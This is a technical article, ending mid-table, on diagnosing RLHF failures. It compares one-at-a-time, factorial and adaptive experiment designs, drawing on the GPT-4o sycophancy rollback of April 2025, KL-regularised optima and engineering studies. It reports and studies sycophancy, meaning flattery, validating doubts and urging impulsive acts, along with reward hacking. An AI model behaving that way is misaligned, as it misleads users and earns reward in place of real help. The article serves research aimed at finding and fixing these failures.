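# Diagnosing RLHF failures: one-at-a-time, factorial and sequential testing of interacting settings

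## RLHF training, reward hacking and what it means for settings to interact

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, and engineers train a second model to predict their judgments. The engineers then train the language model to produce responses that the second model scores highly. In a common failure, the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. To find which part of the training is at fault, engineers usually change one setting, train again and compare the results. That comparison can mislead when the effect of one setting depends on the values of the others.

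### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

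OpenAI builds such updates by testing many minor changes to the training process independently, combining them into a single model and evaluating that model for launch, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each of them "had looked beneficial individually". OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each may have contributed to the sycophancy once they were combined.

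The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable responses. OpenAI believed that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This could happen if training maximizes a weighted sum of signals, because a new term reduces the share of the existing ones even if their weights stay the same. OpenAI did not publish the weights.

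The company did not catch the problem before launch. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the behavior felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the deployment process tracked sycophancy, and the company went with the positive signals from users. In the separate tests, "beneficial" meant beneficial on measures that did not include sycophancy, so one of the changes may well have caused it alone without anyone noticing.

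Other accounts point more firmly to a single cause. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the week of the rollback, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for The New York Times, report that internal teams traced the problem to training that had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. They also report that engineers had built many candidate versions with slightly different recipes, and that the released one stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its responses and came back to it more often. Choosing the winner of such a test selects again for user approval. By their account, the version OpenAI returned to was one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic, so the behavior did not begin with the April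 combination.

The published facts fit several explanations. One change may have caused most of the harm, several may each have added a little until the total was large enough for users to notice, or the changes may have made one another's effects worse. Distinguishing these explanations would require models trained with different combinations of the changes, and OpenAI has published no such experiment. Three changes, each present or absent, allow eight combinations. A process that tests changes singly and then merges them yields at most five: the old model, three models with one change each, and the full combination. Sycophancy scores for those five would show whether the combined effect equals the sum of the separate effects. If it did not, the scores would not identify which pair of changes was responsible.

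### How the training loop works

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides basic RLHF into three steps. In the first, engineers fine-tune a base model, which has only learned to continue text, on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, needed about 10,000 of them. The resulting model answers questions and serves as the starting point, or reference policy, for the later steps. "Policy" is the usual word for the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x.

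In the second step, the model writes two or more responses to each prompt and annotators mark the one they prefer. Some projects also record the strength of the preference on a scale of up to eight points, but the reward model is typically trained only on which response won. It assigns each response y to a prompt x a score r(x,y), fitted so that the probability of y beating another response y′ equals σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley–Terry model. A score difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 percent chance of winning the comparison.

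Reinforcement learning is the last step. The policy samples responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each complete response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for its reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

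Training recipes have since grown. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million demonstrations and a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on about 10,000 prompts. In RLVR, a program such as a test suite or an answer checker computes the reward, so training depends on the quality of that program instead of the quality of a reward model.

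### Reward hacking and overoptimization

Training maximizes a proxy reward, a score that stands in for something nobody can compute directly, such as whether a response helps. In experiments, researchers choose a better measure to treat as the truth, called the gold reward, and keep it out of training.

Reward hacking means earning proxy reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Lambert gives the examples of long, confident-sounding responses that score well but help no more than short ones, and of a policy that repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them a high score. Overoptimization is the stage of training at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Reward hacking can begin before this stage, when a policy exploits its reward on some prompts while its average quality is still improving.

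Overoptimization also differs from overfitting. An overfitted model does worse on new data by the same measure it was trained to improve. An overoptimized policy may score just as well on new prompts, but the measure itself is flawed, so detecting the problem requires a second measure. Lambert recounts how Bai and colleagues at Anthropic split a set of preference data in half in 2022, trained a reward model on each half and optimized a policy against one of the two models. After around 150,000 training samples, gains on that reward model stopped carrying over to the other. Researchers have since fitted a scaling law to the rise and fall of gold reward.

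OpenAI's A/B test in April 2025 could not serve as an independent check on the added reward signal. The signal recorded whether users approved of a response, and the test largely recorded the same thing.

### Where the four settings enter

Four settings that act at different stages come up repeatedly in attempts to explain reward hacking: the quality of the reward model, the strength of the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, the sampling temperature and the data mix.

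| Stage | Data mix | Sampling temperature | Reward model quality | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Which prompts and model answers | Only if a model writes the answers | None | None |
| Preference comparisons | Which prompts, and whose judgments | How much the candidate responses differ | Takes shape here | None |
| Reinforcement learning | Which prompts | How varied the scored responses are | Determines what earns reward | Weight on the penalty |
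| Evaluation | Which test prompts | How varied the tested responses are | None, unless it does the grading | None |

Temperature rescales the model's probabilities before each token is drawn. At 1, the model samples from its own distribution. Lower values favor the most likely tokens, and higher values spread probability more evenly. Temperature can differ between the generation of preference data, the training rollouts (the responses that the policy samples for scoring) and the final evaluation, so changing it in all three means changing three settings at once. Lambert gives 0.7 to 1.0 as a common range for rejection sampling, a simpler method in which the model fine-tunes on its own best-scored responses.

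The data mix has at least as many roles, and changing the comparisons also changes the reward model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture, but do not test, that a reward model becomes more sycophantic when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, since people tend to favor answers that match their own beliefs. If they are right, an engineer who switches annotators changes both the data mix and the quality of the reward model, and no later comparison of the two policies can separate the two effects.

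### The objective and its optimum

In the reinforcement learning step the algorithm searches for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of the responses that π samples. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts weight on responses that are rare under π_ref. The KL coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point to increase reward.

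The problem has an exact solution, which Lambert derives in full. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so the objective is the average of r(x,y) − β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). Dividing by −β turns it into a quantity to minimize, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β. Now let Z(x) be the sum of π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) over all responses. Dividing by Z(x) makes these terms into a probability distribution, and the quantity to minimize becomes the KL divergence between π and that distribution, minus log Z(x). The last term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the optimum is

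π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal policy is thus the reference policy reweighted toward responses with high reward. For two responses a and b to the same prompt, Z(x) cancels, and the odds of a over b are the reference policy's odds multiplied by exp((r(a) − r(b))/β). Reward and the KL coefficient β appear only as a quotient, so halving β has the same effect as doubling every reward. The size of the resulting shift in the odds depends on the gap between the two rewards. In theory, then, the reward model and the KL coefficient cannot affect these probabilities independently.

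The formula has limits as a guide to real runs. Shapira and colleagues point out that practical algorithms approximate the optimum when they run near convergence with a sufficiently expressive model, and engineers often stop earlier. Sampling temperature has no term in it at all. (Readers who turn to their paper should know that it uses β for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a large β there means a weak penalty.)

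### Main effects, conditional effects and interactions

Two settings, A and B, each have two levels, 0 and 1, and y10 is the outcome with A at level 1 and B at level 0. The closed-form optimum gives an example in which a user states a false belief and the reference policy is equally likely to correct it or to agree. The outcome is the probability of a correction after training. A is the KL coefficient, which goes from 1 to 0.5. B is the reward model, which goes from a weaker one that scores the correction 0.2 points above agreement to a stronger one that scores it 1 point above.

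| | B = 0: weaker reward model | B = 1: stronger reward model |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0: β = 1 | y00 = 0.55 | y01 = 0.73 |
| A = 1: β = 0.5 | y10 = 0.60 | y11 = 0.88 |

A conditional effect is the effect of one setting at a fixed choice of the other. Halving β adds 0.05 with the weaker reward model (y10 − y00) and 0.15 with the stronger one (y11 − y01). The main effect is the average of the two, 0.10. The interaction is the difference between them:

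(y11 − y01) − (y10 − y00) = 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10

The interaction is the same if A and B are swapped. Textbooks on experimental design often halve it. An engineer who started at y00 and tried each change separately would find gains of 0.05 and 0.18 and would expect 0.78 from the two together. The combination gives 0.88, and the interaction is the difference of 0.10 between this result and the prediction.

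In this example the interaction changes the size of an effect but not its direction. A smaller β helps with either reward model, so advice based on one also applies to the other. This changes if the weaker reward model is replaced with a faulty one that scores agreement a full point above the correction. Halving β then lowers the probability of a correction from 0.27 to 0.12 with the faulty model, but raises it from 0.73 to 0.88 with the good one. The conditional effects are −0.15 and +0.15, so the interaction is 0.30 and the main effect is zero, and anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the KL coefficient makes no difference.

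A difference in the size of an effect may also reflect the scale of a reward model's scores rather than the model's quality. Noisy comparisons tend to compress the scores, and training on the weaker model in the table at β = 0.2 produces exactly the same policy as training on the stronger one at β = 1. Rescaling cannot remove a reversal of sign, because multiplying the scores by a positive number never changes which response scores higher. The KL coefficient and the KL distance need separate names because the same coefficient can lead to different distances. At β = 1, the policy trained on the stronger reward model ends up at a KL distance of about 0.11 from its start, and the one trained on the weaker model at about 0.005.

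Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of the result. For any behavior, the optimum raises its frequency on a prompt exactly when the behavior correlates positively with exp(r/β), in the notation used here, among the reference policy's responses. For a behavior that is either present or absent, the shift also scales with p(1 − p), where p is its frequency before training. A starting model that almost always corrects the user therefore leaves little agreement to amplify, which is one way the demonstrations can affect the shift. Changing β can also reverse the direction of the shift, even with the same reward model. A few agreeing responses with extreme scores may have little effect under a strong penalty but dominate under a weak one, and an experiment with only two values of β can miss the reversal.

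They also observed that the effect of stronger optimization on sycophancy can reverse sign in real models. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then applied best-of-N selection, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so a larger N means stronger optimization. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

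Part of this result is close to arithmetic, since picking the highest-scoring response tends to pick whatever the reward model scores highly. Less obviously, score gaps measured on one model's responses predicted the direction of change for another model. The experiment crossed optimization pressure with prompt type, and N is only a stand-in for the KL coefficient. It most directly supports an interaction with the data mix, meaning that whether stronger optimization makes a model more sycophantic on average depends on the share of each prompt type.

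### Three views on how to diagnose a failure

One-at-a-time testing changes a single setting, keeps the rest of the recipe fixed and attributes any difference in the results to that setting. It therefore measures each setting's effect conditional on the rest of the recipe. A factorial design runs training with combinations of settings, either all of them or a balanced fraction, to estimate main effects and at least some interactions. A sequential design uses the results so far to choose the next run.

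Much of the disagreement arises because people want different things from a diagnosis. A team with a faulty product needs a recipe that works, and OpenAI's rollback met that need without a theory of which change had done the harm. An explanation must still hold after the next change to the recipe, so it has to account for interactions. How large these usually are is an empirical question. If they are small, effects measured separately will add up well enough to predict a combination, but if they often reverse the sign of an effect, a result from one recipe may be wrong for the next.

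Runs are also noisy and take a lot of compute. Two runs with identical settings but different random seeds can end with different results, and no design can detect an effect smaller than that variation without repeated runs. Lambert reports that individual ablation runs, in which researchers remove or replace one component, can take 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours in studies of large-scale reinforcement learning. Testing four settings one at a time takes five runs, including the baseline. Testing every combination of four settings at two levels each takes sixteen runs, or 160,000 to 1.6 million GPU-hours at that rate, not counting repeat runs to measure the noise.

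## The case for changing one setting at a time

Suppose an engineer finds reward hacking in a policy, raises the KL coefficient and retrains with every other setting unchanged. If the hacking stops, and the difference is larger than the chance variation between repeated runs, the engineer can conclude that the higher coefficient stopped it in this recipe. This requires no assumption about how the settings interact, because the reward model, temperature and data mix were the same in both runs.

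A team repairing a run needs to know what changing a setting does in its own recipe, and comparing two runs that differ only in that setting measures this effect directly. In the earlier example with a good and a faulty reward model, halving the KL coefficient made no difference on average but did harm with the faulty one. A team using the faulty model needs to know about that harm.

Single changes also suit projects that may end early, because the result of each completed change can still be interpreted, whereas an unfinished factorial design loses the balance its analysis depends on. In a lecture transcribed in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lec 18* (2008), the MIT engineer Daniel Frey recalls auditing a maker of farm equipment after the troubled launch of a tractor. The company had planned some 30 experiments but could produce reports on only five. It had never finished the others, in some cases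 because test equipment broke down. *Experimentation and Robust Design of Engineering Systems* (Frey, 2008), the slides for the lecture, quotes an engineer whose team cancelled its remaining experiments because the third had produced a good enough solution.

### Current guidance

Researchers in computing still recommend changing one setting at a time, with reservations. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) describes the usual procedure as fixing sensible defaults for every parameter, then varying one at a time across its range. He calls such sweeps the "right starting point when you have many parameters and limited time". They need relatively few runs, are easy to plot, and quickly show readers roughly where a system's behavior changes.

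He also warns that single changes cannot detect interactions. Suppose a job-scheduling algorithm helps only when the load is high and a few jobs are very long. A sweep over load with ordinary jobs misses the benefit, and so does a sweep over job lengths at low load. His advice therefore supports single changes as a first look at a system, but he recommends a factorial grid afterwards if the budget allows.

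*NanoResearch* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule for a system of AI agents that plans experiments, runs them, writes the paper and stores procedures for later projects. One published example tells the agent to remove or simplify exactly one component per ablation and to keep the data, optimizer, training schedule and evaluation script fixed. It forbids combining changes in one ablation "because this makes attribution impossible".

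Changing one setting at a time is the right rule for a single comparison. If two settings change at once, there is no way to tell how much each contributed to the difference in score. The rule does not hold in general, because testing a planned set of combinations can separate the effects.

Under the same stored rule, when removing a component makes the model much smaller, the agent should add a control with a matching number of parameters, because the edit has changed both the component and the model's size. Similarly, in RLHF, changing the reward model can also change the scale of its scores, so an engineer who wants to change only its quality has to rescale the scores or adjust the KL coefficient.

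### Fixed and adaptive plans

In a fixed-baseline plan, every run differs from the same baseline in one setting. The runs do not depend on one another, so a team with enough hardware can train them all at once. In an adaptive plan, the engineer keeps each change that improves the result and tries the next change on top of it. Each run has to wait for the one before it, so the plan is slow when each run takes days.

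An adaptive plan ends with a recipe that engineers have already trained and measured. After a fixed-baseline plan, they tend to combine all the changes that helped, which produces a recipe they have not yet trained or measured. OpenAI's practice of testing changes separately and then merging them resembles a fixed-baseline plan, although the company evaluated the merged model before launch.

*A role for "one-factor-at-a-time" experimentation in parameter design* (Frey, Engelhardt and Greitzer, 2003) illustrates the adaptive plan with seven settings, A to G, each at level 1 or 2. The numbers are invented, and a larger response is better.

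| Trial | Change tried | Settings at level 2 | Response | Previous best | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None | 6.5 | None | Baseline |
| 2 | A | A | 7.5 | 6.5 | Keep |
| 3 | B | A, B | 6.7 | 7.5 | Undo |
| 4 | C | A, C | 6.9 | 7.5 | Undo |
| 5 | D | A, D | 10.1 | 7.5 | Keep |
| 6 | E | A, D, E | 9.8 | 10.1 | Undo |
| 7 | F | A, D, F | 10.0 | 10.1 | Undo |
| 8 | G | A, D, G | 9.9 | 10.1 | Undo |

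The engineer compares each trial with the best one so far, which is not always the previous one. The response rises from 6.7 in trial 3 to 6.9 in trial 4, but the engineer rejects the change to C because trial 2 reached 7.5. The procedure ends with A and D at level 2 and the other settings at level 1, which is the combination tested in trial 5. In general, testing n settings with k levels each takes n(k − 1) + 1 trials.

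The last three decisions depend on differences of 0.1 to 0.3, which noise could easily reverse. Choosing the wrong level for a setting with a small effect does little harm. Noise is much less likely to hide the large effect of D.

### A comparison on 66 engineering responses

Most textbooks on experimental design advise against changing one setting at a time. Frey and his co-authors tested whether this advice holds when the aim is only to get a better result. They collected 27 published experiments from mechanical, chemical, electrical, civil and materials engineering. The original experimenters had measured every combination of three to six settings, often for several outcomes, giving 66 outcomes in all. Frey's team could therefore simulate any test plan by looking up the result of each run.

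They compared the adaptive plan with orthogonal arrays, which are sets of runs in which each level of each setting appears equally often. For each array, they estimated the main effect of every setting and chose its better level. Both methods had the same number of runs. If the adaptive plan finished with runs left over, they went back to the first setting and continued until they had used them all.

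Each simulation ran 1,000 times. Each run used a random starting point and order for the adaptive plan, and randomly assigned settings to columns for the array. The team added random noise to every result it looked up in the table, then scored the chosen combination without noise. A score of 0 equaled the average of all combinations, and 100 equaled the best combination in the table. At a noise strength of 1, noise produced as much variation, in mean squares, as the settings did. Interaction strength was the share of the settings' variation that main effects did not explain.

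The table gives the average scores, with the adaptive plan first and the orthogonal array second.

| Strength of interactions | Responses | No noise | Noise 0.2 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | 19 | 100 / 99 | 98 / 98 | 89 / 92 | 69 / 75 |
| 0.1 to 0.25 | 16 | 96 / 90 | 93 / 89 | 83 / 84 | 64 / 70 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 10 | 86 / 67 | 82 / 62 | 72 / 64 | 56 / 50 |
| Above 0.5 | 21 | 80 / 39 | 77 / 34 | 70 / 35 | 59 / 35 |

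As a rule of thumb, the adaptive plan did better on average if noise was below a quarter of the factor effects or if interactions made up more than a quarter of them. (One sentence in the paper's results section has "greater" instead of "less", which contradicts the tables and the abstract.) The interaction condition matters more, because nearly all of the adaptive plan's large advantages occur where interactions are strong. When interactions are weak and there is little noise, both methods come close to the best combination, so the choice between them hardly matters.

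Strong interactions were common in this sample, exceeding a quarter of the effects in 31 of the 66 responses. Where the original experiment had no repeat runs, the team attributed all variation beyond the main effects to interactions, though some of it must have been measurement error. They acknowledge that this may overstate interactions, so the count may be too high. Measurement error may also make the adaptive plan look better than it is, because the simulation reuses the original data and treats a lucky measurement as a real improvement when the plan finds it.

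None of the study's responses comes from machine learning. Four RLHF settings are within the study's limit of six, but using its results would require estimates of noise and interaction strength for RLHF. Repeating the baseline with new random seeds would give an estimate of the noise. Interaction strength is harder to estimate, and the study's advice is to rely on experience with similar systems, which a team facing a new kind of failure may not have.

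Another objection is that the study compared the adaptive plan with a small array. Frey says in the lecture that some engineers in industry rarely used arrays this small because they thought the risk of confusing main effects with interactions was too great. The study therefore favors the adaptive plan over the smallest balanced design, but not over factorial designs in general.

### Why strong interactions can favor the adaptive plan

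One of the 27 experiments, which sprayed alumina coatings using small detonations, shows the mechanism. It aimed to make the coating less porous by varying four settings: the gas mixture, the gas flow, the detonation frequency and the spraying distance. Averaged over the other settings, porosity was 4.7 percent at the lower frequency and 6.3 percent at the higher one. Analysing main effects therefore led to the lower frequency every time, and the arrays ended at a porosity of 2.13 or 2.17 percent.

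The best of the sixteen combinations used the higher frequency and had a porosity of 1.02 percent. With the other three settings at their best levels, the effect of frequency reverses, and lowering it raises porosity from 1.02 to 2.13 percent. An adaptive plan can detect this reversal because it tests frequency at the settings then in use. Without noise, it reached an average porosity of 1.5 percent, about 90 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 75 percent for the arrays. Its advantage disappeared at a noise strength of about 0.6. At a strength of 1, it achieved only 52 percent of the possible improvement, while the arrays had lost little.

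Frey and Hungjen Wang published a general account in 2006, which Frey sets out in the lecture slides. They assume n settings, each coded as −1 or +1, and a response

y = Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + ε

where the second sum runs over all pairs of settings. The main-effect coefficients βᵢ, the interaction coefficients βᵢⱼ and the noise ε are independent and normal with mean zero, and their standard deviations are σ_M, σ_I and σ_ε. Switching the first setting changes the response by twice the quantity β₁ + Σ β₁ⱼxⱼ, apart from noise. This quantity contains the main effect and all n − 1 interactions of that setting, evaluated at the current levels of the others. The engineer cannot tell the terms apart, but their sum is what determines whether the switch pays off.

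If the engineer keeps whichever level gave the better run, the expected gain from the first decision is

√(2/π) · (σ_M² + (n − 1)σ_I²) / √(σ_M² + (n − 1)σ_I² + σ_ε²/2)

Without noise the fraction reduces to √(σ_M² + (n − 1)σ_I²), so stronger interactions make the gain larger. The same interactions distort a small orthogonal array's estimates of main effects. Frey and Rajesh Jugulum (2003) had reached a similar explanation for why one-at-a-time plans sometimes beat orthogonal arrays. In their simulations of five engineering systems, one-at-a-time plans consistently benefited, for some types of system, from interactions that they could not estimate.

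Frey calls an interaction "exploited" if the final settings make it contribute in the desired direction. By chance this would happen half the time. In the lecture he says a typical interaction among seven settings is exploited perhaps 60 percent of the time, and the largest interaction in the system up to 80 percent. With interactions half as large as main effects and noise a quarter as large, eight runs out of a possible 128 yield about 80 percent of the maximum gain. The gain accumulates almost evenly across steps, so a team that stops halfway has about half of it.

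In this model, the adaptive plan does better even when noise is as large as the main effects, provided that interactions are at least a quarter the size of the main effects. Frey considers a ratio of one quarter typical of engineered systems. This ratio compares the sizes of individual effects, whereas the quarter in the 2003 study is the interactions' share of the total variation. For seven settings, the ratio corresponds to a share of about 16 percent. The model also leaves out interactions among three or more settings.

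Wang gives a Bayesian justification for the same plan in his 2007 doctoral thesis, *Sequential optimization through adaptive design of experiments*. He argues that when information arrives one run at a time, changing one setting and keeping the better level is an efficient way to respond to it.

### When single changes are economical, and how to repair them

The statistician Cuthbert Daniel defended one-at-a-time plans in 1973 on narrower grounds, for cases where results come quickly and effects are large. He had already pointed out in *Fractional Replication in Industrial Research* that results arrive much faster in factories than in agriculture, where the theory of factorial experiments began. A scientist who changes one setting at a time can react to each run. Daniel reckoned that anyone who learns a good deal this way must be dealing with effects "at least three or four times his average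 random error per trial".

The threshold follows from the error in comparing two runs. If each result has random error σ, the difference between them has error √2·σ. The comparison then gets the direction of a 4σ effect right 99.8 percent of the time, but that of a 1σ effect only 76 percent of the time. Frey accepts far more noise because he aims only for a good average improvement. Being right three times out of four is enough for that, but not for a reliable conclusion about any one setting. Reinforcement learning on a large model fits Daniel's conditions badly if a run takes weeks, but a small model that reproduces the failure in hours may fit them well.

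Interactions bias a one-at-a-time estimate of a main effect, because each of the other settings stays at one level. Daniel described five kinds of plan that handle this bias differently, and Foster (2009) summarizes them in *Combining Adaptive and Designed Statistical Experimentation*. In the table, a letter means that the setting is at its new level, and "base" means that no setting is at its new level.

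| Plan | How it proceeds |
|---|---|
| Standard | Changes one setting at a time from the same baseline: base, a, b, c |
| Strict | Leaves each change in place, whatever its result: base, a, ab, abc |
| Paired | Makes the same change on two parallel setups with opposite backgrounds: base and a on one, bc and abc on the other |
| Free | Starts with part of a factorial design, then adds runs to separate explanations that fit equally well |
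| Curved | Sweeps a setting that is easy to change, alters the others, then sweeps again |

In RLHF, the curved plan suits sampling temperature, which engineers can change at evaluation without retraining. They can therefore sweep it for every policy they have.

The paired plan removes the main source of bias. It has the same form as the first worked example in the previous section, where halving the KL coefficient with each of two reward models gave both a main effect and an interaction.

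With more settings, a few extra runs achieve much the same. Foster notes that the strict plan base, a, ab, abc can continue with bc and c. For the four RLHF settings, a team would switch the KL coefficient, the reward model, the temperature and the data mix to their new values one at a time, then switch them back in the same order until only the data mix was still new. This takes eight runs, three more than the basic plan and half as many as the full factorial. Comparing each run with the next, and the last run with the baseline, gives two differences for every setting, with all the other settings at opposite levels in the two.

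Averaging the two differences removes every two-way interaction from the estimate of a setting's main effect. If the differences are further apart than noise would explain, the setting interacts with at least one other, but the gap does not show which. A small gap is weaker evidence that the setting has no interactions, because interactions of opposite sign can cancel.

### Limits of the method

Without such additions, the method measures only conditional effects. When used for diagnosis, the adaptive plan has the further drawback of measuring each effect with the other settings at different levels. In the eight-trial example, changing A adds 1.0 with D at level 1, and changing D adds 2.6 with A at level 2. We can't conclude from this that D matters more, because the plan never measures A's effect with D at its new level.

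The result can also depend on the order of the changes. In the coating experiment, an engineer who starts from the combination with a porosity of 9.57 percent and changes frequency, gas mixture, gas flow and distance, in that order, ends at 2.13 percent. One who starts there but changes the mixture and the flow before the frequency ends at 1.02 percent, also in five runs. The first engineer lowered the frequency while that still helped and never returned to it. A sixth run with the frequency restored would find the better combination.

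Frey reports that the order in which settings are changed makes little difference on average, but the starting point matters a lot. In his simulations of a sheet-metal process, the adaptive plan beat the array at every level of noise when he assumed that engineers had a 75 percent chance of starting each setting at its better level. For RLHF, this favors starting from the most trustworthy earlier recipe. Sudarsanam and Frey (2011) propose running several adaptive plans from different starting points and pooling their conclusions, which takes several times as many runs.

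An adaptive plan also improves only what the team measures. If an engineer judges each run by its proxy reward, they will keep changes that make the policy better at hacking that reward. The engineer has to compare runs on a separate measure of quality, as close to a gold reward as possible.

Frey's results are about improving performance, but he and his co-authors acknowledge that the knowledge gained from an experiment can be just as valuable. In their example, the jump to 10.1 in trial 5 may be due to D alone or to D in combination with A. A ninth trial, with D at level 2 and A back at level 1, would separate the two. Apart from noise, a response of 9.1 would mean that D adds 2.6 at either level of A, and a response of 6.5 would mean that D works only when A is at level 2. A team that just wants a good recipe can skip this trial unless it expects to change A in the next release.

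## The case for varying settings together in a factorial design

With the ninth trial, the engineer in that example would have run all four combinations of A and D, which make up the smallest factorial design. Statisticians who favor factorial designs would have planned all four runs from the start, because together the runs measure each setting's effect twice and show whether one setting changes the effect of the other.

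### Fisher's argument

Ronald Fisher, who worked at the Rothamsted agricultural research station in England, made the original case in *The arrangement of field experiments* (1926). He rejected the common advice to ask nature one question at a time. He expected a better response to "a logical and carefully thought out questionnaire", because a single question often has no answer until the experimenter has dealt with another. For example, if a fertilizer helps one variety of wheat and harms a second, nobody can say what the fertilizer does without naming the variety.

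Later statisticians put more weight on efficiency. *One-Factor-at-a-Time Versus Designed Experiments* (Czitrom, 1999) gives examples from semiconductor manufacturing. In one, an engineer planned three runs to compare the pressure and temperature of a standard annealing process with those of a new one. No run combined the new pressure with the standard temperature. Adding that combination makes the plan a full factorial, in which all 48 wafers help estimate both the temperature effect and the interaction between temperature and pressure. If three runs had shared the 48 wafers equally, each comparison would have used only 32.

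In another of Czitrom's examples, four factorial runs replace six runs that vary time and temperature one at a time. Unlike the four, the six include two runs of the same middle recipe, which give an estimate of the noise, and values on both sides of the middle, which can show whether the response curves. However, they give no estimate of the interaction between time and temperature, because no run moves both settings away from the middle.

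### Every run informs every effect

The gain in precision is easiest to see with seven settings, each with two levels. Suppose each result has an independent random error with variance σ². A one-at-a-time plan takes eight runs, one at the baseline and one for each changed setting. The estimated effect of a setting is the difference between the result with that setting changed and the baseline result, so its variance is σ² + σ² = 2σ². That estimate does not use the other six runs.

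We can study the same seven settings in eight runs with a balanced plan. We code the two levels of each setting as −1 and +1. The eight runs use the eight combinations of A, B and C, and we set the other four settings by multiplication: D = AB, E = AC, F = BC and G = ABC. Each setting is then at +1 in four runs and at −1 in the other four, and within each group of four, the other six settings are each at +1 twice and −1 twice.

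To estimate the effect of A, the engineer subtracts the average of the four runs with A at −1 from the average of the four with A at +1. The effects of the other settings cancel if they are additive. An average of four results has variance σ²/4, so the difference has variance σ²/4 + σ²/4 = σ²/2. The same eight results give an equally precise estimate for each of the other six settings.

The factorial design estimates each effect with a quarter of the variance of the one-at-a-time plan. To match it with single changes, the engineer could run each of the eight configurations four times, for 32 runs in total. Running the baseline six times and each of the seven changes three times would give the same variance in 27 runs.

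The condition that effects add matters a great deal here because, with D = AB, the estimated effect of D includes any interaction between A and B. It also includes the interactions of C with G and of E with F, since both products equal AB. Each of the seven main effects is mixed with three interactions in this way. Small orthogonal arrays have the same weakness, which is why they did worse than the adaptive plan in Frey's comparison when interactions were strong. Studying fewer settings in the same eight runs reduces the problem.

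### An invented failure with two interactions

The following example uses invented numbers. A healthy RLHF recipe hacks its reward on 2 percent of test prompts, and a later recipe does so on 56 percent. Four settings changed between the two, each coded 0 in the healthy recipe and 1 in the failed one: W is a weak reward model, K a low KL coefficient, T a high sampling temperature and D contaminated data. The hack rate in percent is

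2 + W + K + T + D + 30WK + 20KD

Each change adds 1 point by itself. A low KL coefficient adds another 30 points if the reward model is weak, because the policy can move far enough to exploit the reward model's errors. It adds another 20 points if the data are contaminated, because the policy can amplify bad behaviors it learned from them. Temperature doesn't interact with any of the other settings.

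| Setting | Hack rate if the engineer adds only this change to the healthy recipe | Hack rate if the engineer reverses only this change in the failed recipe |
|---|---|---|
| W: weak reward model | 2 → 3 | 56 → 25 |
| K: low KL coefficient | 2 → 3 | 56 → 5 |
| T: high temperature | 2 → 3 | 56 → 55 |
| D: contaminated data | 2 → 3 | 56 → 35 |

An engineer who starts from the healthy recipe and makes each of the four changes alone finds them all harmless. Their effects add up to 4 points, so the engineer would expect the failed recipe to have a hack rate of 6 percent, which is 50 points below its actual rate. An engineer who starts from the failed recipe and reverses each change alone finds that the hack rate falls by 31, 51, 1 and 21 points. These reductions add up to 104 points, although the two recipes differ by only 54, and subtracting them all from the failed recipe's rate would give an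 impossible −48 percent.

The effect of the weak reward model is 1 point with the old KL coefficient and 31 points with the new one. Each engineer saw only one of these conditions, and neither made a measurement error.

Restoring the KL coefficient alone reduces the hack rate to 5 percent. But the repaired recipe still has a weak reward model and contaminated data, and a team that doesn't know how these interact with the KL coefficient may lower it again in a later release.

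### Eight runs instead of sixteen

A full factorial design for this failure has sixteen runs, from which the team can calculate the overall average, four main effects, six two-way interactions, four three-way interactions and one four-way interaction. A fractional factorial design uses a balanced subset of those runs. In the half fraction below, − marks a setting's healthy level and + its failed level. The team runs every combination of W, K and T and sets D to the product of their signs.

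| W | K | T | D = WKT | WK | TD | Hack rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | − | + | + | 2 |
| + | − | − | + | − | − | 4 |
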